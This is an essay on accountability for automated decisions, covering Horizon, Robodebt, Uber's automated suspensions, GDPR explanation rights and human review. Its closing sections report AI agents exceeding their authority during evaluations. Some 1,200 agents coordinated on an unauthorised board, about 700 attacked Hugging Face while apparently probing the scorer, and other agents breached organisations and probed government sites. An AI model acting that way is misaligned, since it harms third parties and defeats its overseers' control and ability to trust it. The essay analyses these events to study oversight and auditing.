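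The department could test such letters before sending them by taking old files on which an independent panel had agreed, planting mistakes in some of the letters, and asking volunteers with similar conditions whether they would appeal. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a related design for reasoning traces, in which participants try to find the step that contains a planted error and say how far they would rely on the reasoning. A good letter would make people more willing to appeal against mistaken refusals and less willing to appeal against sound ones. If it made people less willing to appeal against either kind, by the same amount, then it would be more persuasive but would not help claimants like Joan spot the department's mistakes.

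## Who answered when automated systems did harm

We invented Joan's department and gave it managers who want to know when their letters mislead people. Real organisations have used software to accuse people of theft, demand money from them and cut off their income, and some did not want to know when the software was wrong. Whether anyone put things right depended on who could ask questions, what records they could see, who had to answer, and what happened if the answers were bad.

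### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In the late 1990s the British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon, later run by the computer company Fujitsu. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and their contracts made them liable for missing money. If Horizon recorded more cash than a branch held, the Post Office demanded the difference, and it prosecuted many people who could not explain it.

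Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from the Horizon software, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). There were 90 convictions in the previous eleven years, so the rate rose from about eight a year to more than fifty. Anyone who saw those totals had reason to ask whether subpostmasters had become dishonest or the software was faulty. But each defendant knew only about their own branch, and Post Office staff told many of them that nobody else was having trouble.

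A change in the law had made the prosecutions easier. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors could use a computer record only if they showed that the computer was working properly. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office wanted this rule removed because a prosecution could fail just by not meeting the rule's technical requirements. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, recommended repeal in 1997, and it took effect in 2000. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

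A defendant can rebut this presumption with evidence of a fault, and the prosecution then has to prove that the computer worked. But a subpostmaster could see little more than the figures on her own screen. Fujitsu had a log of known errors, and its staff could alter branch accounts remotely, though the Post Office denied this remote access for years. Before Seema Misra's trial in 2010, her lawyers asked repeatedly for more of Horizon's data. The trial went ahead without it, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

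The presumption also encourages a mistake about probability. Suppose that in one year 50 of 10,000 subpostmasters steal, and Horizon shows a false shortfall at 1% of branches. The Post Office would then find about 150 shortfalls, 100 of them false. A court needs to know how often an unexplained shortfall is real, and in this example only one in three is, even though Horizon is right about 99% of branches.

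The subpostmasters made progress once they sued the Post Office as a group, which let them compare their experiences, pay for expert witnesses and obtain the error log. In 2019 the group of 555 won a High Court ruling that faults in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021. In May 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of quashing convictions by statute, in the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act.

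### Where reform of the presumption stands

The government asked for views on the presumption in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (January 2025). Its press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, stated that the Horizon scandal had proved the presumption flawed. But the Ministry of Justice argued that the miscarriages of justice happened because people deliberately failed to examine and disclose evidence, and that changing the presumption would not prevent this. BCS, the professional body for computing, reported that the ministry also worried that extra proof about computers would slow down trials.

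The ministry is partly right. Fujitsu employees vouched for Horizon in court, so a prosecutor willing to withhold the error log could probably have found a witness to satisfy the old rule too. But that rule would at least have made the prosecution call a witness whom the defence could question about the system. Without it, the defendant has to raise the first doubt, and the prosecution holds the records she needs to do so.

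One academic proposal, the *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence*, would shift the burden of proof to the prosecution and its expert witnesses. It would sort technology into complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated technologies, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules, and adjust the scrutiny to each. This could spare courts a long argument about every breath-testing device. Ordinary business software would need careful treatment, though, because a reform that reserved the closest scrutiny for artificial intelligence might have left Horizon, an accounting system, without enough scrutiny.

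In September 2026 the government's website still listed the exercise as a closed call for evidence, which suggests that the presumption remains in place. Ministers have moved further on disclosure. UK Parliament's *Update on the Government Response to Part One of the Independent Review* (2026) records a commitment to modernise disclosure, after a review by the barrister Jonathan Fisher made 45 recommendations. Better disclosure would have helped Misra more than a new presumption alone, if somebody could have enforced it against a prosecutor that also owned the software.

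### How Robodebt turned a yearly income into a debt

Horizon's faults were hard to find, but the fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme was arithmetic that anyone could have checked. Stopping the scheme still took more than four years.

Australians on some benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. From 2015 the government compared these reports with annual income records from the tax office. If the two seemed inconsistent and the recipient did not explain the difference, it divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

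Suppose a woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the second half. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | A$1,500 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | A$750 | A$750 |
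| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit she should have received on her real earnings | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit that averaging allows her while out of work | n/a | A$200 |

She reported her income honestly and received the right amount. Averaging her income makes it look as if the government overpaid her by A$300 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$3,900 in total. The scheme could also add a 10% fee, bringing the bill to A$4,290. The method would have been accurate if she had earned A$750 every fortnight. It therefore worked for people with steady jobs but failed for the casual and seasonal workers who were most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

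Officials had previously done more of the checking themselves, for example by asking employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to produce payslips or bank statements that could be several years old, and some of their employers no longer existed. If they couldn't, or if the letter went to an old address, the averaged figure stood, so the government was claiming money from people without having shown that they owed it.

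Someone who read her letter carefully might have noticed the averaging. But the wrong figure came from the department's method, and she had to disprove it with records she might never have kept. A subpostmaster was in a similar position with Horizon, except that the records she lacked did exist, and her opponent held them.

### Tribunal rulings that did not stop the scheme

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. In several cases in 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that an averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. The defect he found affected the whole scheme, but a ruling at this first level decided only the case before him. The hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish its decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily use those rulings.

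The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, which published its reasons, so a loss there would have been much harder to ignore. Instead, it chose to accept the individual defeats and keep sending debts to everyone else. Like Joan's department with its faulty agent, it had a financial reason not to fix the method, because it had to refund only the few people who appealed while the rest kept paying.

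The first court challenge also ended without a ruling. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left her with nothing to dispute. The department also wiped Deanna Amato's debt, but she persisted with her claim. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis, and the court made orders to that effect. The government had stopped relying on averaging alone a few days earlier.

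Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which could compel witnesses and documents, reported in 2023. It found that a government lawyer had advised against income averaging before the scheme began. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted an opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft. The commission also found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, an independent watchdog that investigated the scheme in 2017. The Ombudsman could ask questions and receive documents, so it had the formal means to hold the department to account, but it relied on the people it was investigating to be candid.

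The consequences were larger for the Australian government than for individual officials. The government settled a class action by refunding or cancelling debts and paying A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that twelve current and former officials had broken the code of conduct. It could not discipline those who had already left, so its penalties are a weak deterrent because officials can avoid them by retiring.

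### Uber's automatic suspensions

Uber drivers had no employer's tribunal to appeal to, but they could complain under privacy law. In 2020 a French human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers to CNIL, the French data protection authority. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the case went to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands.

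In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently blocked drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while they were blocked. The authority found that Uber had broken the law by making these decisions without any human involvement and by not telling drivers enough about them.

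Some of the suspicions were that drivers took unnecessary detours or accepted trips they didn't intend to complete. Software can detect such patterns, but a driver may have taken a detour because a road was closed. Someone who asked him might have learned this in a minute, much as Keane could have learned about Joan's three days in bed.

Uber disputes part of the finding. CNA's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber told Reuters it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The number of drivers matters to whether the fine is proportionate, but the court will need records of who looked at each case and when to determine whether a person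 reviewed each decision.

The authority calculated the fine from Uber's turnover. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts it at about 1.85% of the company's 2025 worldwide turnover of €44.5 billion, against a legal maximum of 4%. The fine is large enough to get a board's attention, but it came slowly. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber says it ended the fraud process in 2021 and the deactivations based on ratings in 2022, about four years before the penalty. The court may also reduce or annul the fine. PPC Land cites an analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge.

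A fine does not compensate drivers for lost earnings, so PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that had helped the French drivers seek data about the decisions, is preparing a class action to seek compensation. In a separate case, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*, an Amsterdam court found that Uber had disobeyed an order to explain the automated dismissal of two drivers, from Britain and Portugal. Uber had argued that explaining more would reveal trade secrets. The court ordered it to pay the drivers €584,000 in penalties, far less than the regulator's fine, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

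### What European law lets people ask for

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, is the basis for these cases. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may use such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits them or the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A law that permits such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

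In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted the Article 15 right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in case C-203/22. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of how personal data had actually been used to reach the result. Showing how far different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but a complex formula or a list of every step in the calculation would not.

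The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. A tribunal could examine the program in Joan's case in roughly the same way, without publishing its code.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, also gives affected people the right to ask for an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including decisions that a person made with a machine's advice. The European Commission's first draft of the Act gave affected people no rights of their own, as AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) points out.

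| Right | Decisions it covers | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Fully automated decisions with serious effects | Her own data, the logic of the decision and its likely consequences |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with serious effects | Depending on the legal basis, human intervention, a chance to give her view, and a way to contest the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions with serious adverse effects, based on certain high-risk AI systems | The system's role in the decision, and the main elements of the decision |

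Systems that assess eligibility for public benefits are on the Act's high-risk list. But an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those rules determine which systems Article 86 covers, so claimants probably can't use it much before then.

### What Joan could obtain

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on explaining automated decisions. Under the draft, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), organisations should give everyone a general explanation, usually before the decision, of the types of data they use and how much each factor counts overall. On request, they should also give a person a specific explanation of their own case.

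Suppose Joan lives in the Netherlands and the program refuses her the benefit with no official involved. Under the draft, she could obtain the personal data it used, the weight of each factor in her case, any score it gave her and an explanation of how these led to the refusal. The department would normally have a month to reply, and could take up to two more in a complicated case. It could also tell her what would have changed the decision, such as evidence that she could not repeat the walk, so that she would know what to send.

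This sort of answer can also reveal that a system is unfair. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) retells a case from the draft, in which an automated system refused a Finnish man a loan. When he asked why, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. He would not have suspected this from what he knew about his own finances.

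Joan could not insist on seeing the program's code or another claimant's file, so her adviser still couldn't use these rights to compare her case with Doyle's. She could ask what the program was for, but the department would not have to defend the fifty-metre rule to her. The department could also limit an explanation if it showed a specific risk that the full version would expose a trade secret or help claimants manipulate the system. It would then have to say that it had left something out and why, and explain as much as possible.

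If the language-model agent had made the decision, the department could not have relied on its account of why. According to PPC Land, the draft does not count a model's explanation of itself as a valid explanation under the GDPR. In the draft's example, a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and explains that 3 times 3 is 9. This justifies the answer but does not show how the model found it.

The rule fits the evidence that models often leave out hints that influenced them. METR's experiments showed that reasoning traces can still help an investigator, so the rule doesn't justify throwing them away. The department would need further evidence, such as the results of rerunning Joan's file with the walk removed.

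The draft is even stricter about opaque models, which the authority thinks no existing technique seems able to explain adequately. Before using such a model, an organisation must work out whether it can meet its duties at all. A strict reading of this requirement could prevent the department from letting the agent decide alone. The authority planned to publish final guidance later in 2026, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*. Organisations that use complex models had good reason to ask for a softer version.

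### When a human being has to be involved

The department might escape most of these duties by paying Keane to approve the agent's refusals. Article 22 applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so the argument would depend on whether his minute with each file counted as a human decision.

European regulators and courts have tried to stop organizations from avoiding responsibility for automated decisions by giving a human a nominal role. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency Schufa that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that the Dutch data protection authority's guidelines of July 2025 require human intervention to be more than symbolic. According to PPC Land, an earlier draft called for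 reviewers who have real authority to overrule the algorithm and do so when they should.

The authority found that nobody had been involved in the Uber case, which made human involvement simple to judge. It is harder to judge when an organisation has employees somewhere in the process. In November 2026 the authority reported that the Dutch tax office did not meet its requirements in ten of twelve areas. The tax office could not demonstrate meaningful human intervention in decisions that used algorithms, and it did not have enough systems to record which employees looked at which personal data, according to Metro's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026).

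These two failures may be connected. Suppose a taxpayer complains that nobody read her file. A log showing that an official had it open for twenty minutes would give the office some evidence against her complaint. Without a log, the office has only the official's word. Missing records therefore hurt a conscientious office as well as the people who deal with it. The tax office said it would take several more years to put data protection fully in order.

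The authority found similar problems in a study of 29 debt collection agencies in October 2026. Some used AI and social media to estimate whether people could pay, and some made decisions entirely automatically. Katja Mur, a board member at the authority, wanted an employee "of flesh and blood" who could account for each decision, according to Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026). The trade association agreed that serious decisions need human assessment, but said it could not yet judge whether the findings reflected its members' practice. The authority arranged to discuss the findings with the industry in December.

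Mur's demand makes sense only if the employee has enough time and power to change the decision. Otherwise, he is in the moral crumple zone, like Keane, who took the blame for refusals he could not properly check. The debtor must also know she can ask for him. In April 2026 the authority published a survey in which almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for this.

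The right under Article 22 may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. An organisation could then automate a decision even if a person was available to make it. Uber might have had a better defence under that wording.

### AI agents that exceeded their authority

Joan, the drivers and the subpostmasters all knew that something had happened to them. When AI agents act without authorisation on other people's computers, the victims may not notice, and the company that built the agent may hold the best records.

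Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, noticed an attack on its systems and disclosed it a few days later, on 16 July 2026. On 20 July OpenAI found that a large group of its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, published their own findings the same day.

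METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had thought were isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their discussions left a written record of a kind that rarely exists when people break rules together. METR could therefore examine what the agents seemed to be trying to achieve, as well as which systems they had reached.

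It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This conclusion relies on the agents' stated reasons to judge their actual ones, and we have seen that stated reasons can mislead. The agents' messages are still better evidence than one agent's explanation to its developer afterwards, because the agents wrote them to coordinate with each other and much of what they wrote can be checked against what they did.

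METR could not compel OpenAI to hand anything over. It could investigate only because OpenAI cooperated, which OpenAI had good reasons to do once the victim had made the attack public. Officials with more authority also investigated AI companies. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach in September. According to Axios, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating several AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

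The public learned about some other incidents much later. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations that went back to April. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites during the summer, and hours later it paused training of its latest models, as the Associated Press reported. In both cases, the company whose agents were responsible gave the first full public account. It had also decided what to look for in its logs, what counted as an incident and when to announce it.

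A company's account of its own incident may be accurate and complete. Both companies disclosed embarrassing facts, which is some evidence of good faith. But outsiders can't tell from the account alone what the company missed or left out. The Hugging Face reports are better evidence because METR and Redwood also described the incident, though they relied on OpenAI for much of their access.

A company may also have a financial reason to delay disclosure, because honesty pays, as it did for Keane, only if the chance of being caught is high enough. If exposure would cost three times as much as prompt disclosure, disclosure is cheaper only when the chance of exposure is above one third. That chance was high after Hugging Face had reported the attack, but it may be very low when an agent looks around a website and leaves no trace that the owner recognises. Victims can't make exposure more likely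 in such cases, but someone with the right to examine the developer's logs could.

### Who can make an AI developer answer

In September 2026 the AI companies and the American government proposed ways to give outsiders that access. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

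Embedded evaluators could see a great deal without waiting for a victim to complain, and they could examine an incident while the logs still existed and the engineers remembered what they had done. They would also answer Nguyen's objection that overseers often can't understand expert work. But a developer that has only promised to admit evaluators can restrict their access or ask them to leave. The evaluators may also come to like their colleagues or hope for jobs at the company. Their usefulness would depend largely on whether they could publish findings the company disliked, and whether outsiders would learn if it turned them away.

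On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". If a company dismisses its auditor or refuses to answer a question, the government can complain in public or apply other pressure, but the accord sets no penalty.

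The accord still has some value, because a company that breaks a public promise may lose customers or staff. Bovens counted such informal consequences as part of accountability. But they depend on people finding out about the broken promise, and the public won't learn of it from an auditor who reports privately to the board.

Illinois's SB 315 legally requires audits of AI developers. A developer can't refuse a required audit because it dislikes the auditor's questions, and the state can enforce the requirement even when no victim has come forward. SB 315 is therefore closer to the Dutch authority's power over Uber than to METR's position at OpenAI. But the Dutch authority was investigating a complaint about particular people who had lost their income, while an auditor has to decide what to examine.

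An auditor who only checks that an AI developer has a safety policy and has filled in the right forms could find little except faulty paperwork, as the Indonesian road audits mostly did. She would learn more by choosing a random sample of agent runs herself, reading the original logs and comparing them with the incidents the company had reported. If 1% of the runs contained an unreported action that she could recognise, a sample of 300 would very probably include at least one, by the rule of three.
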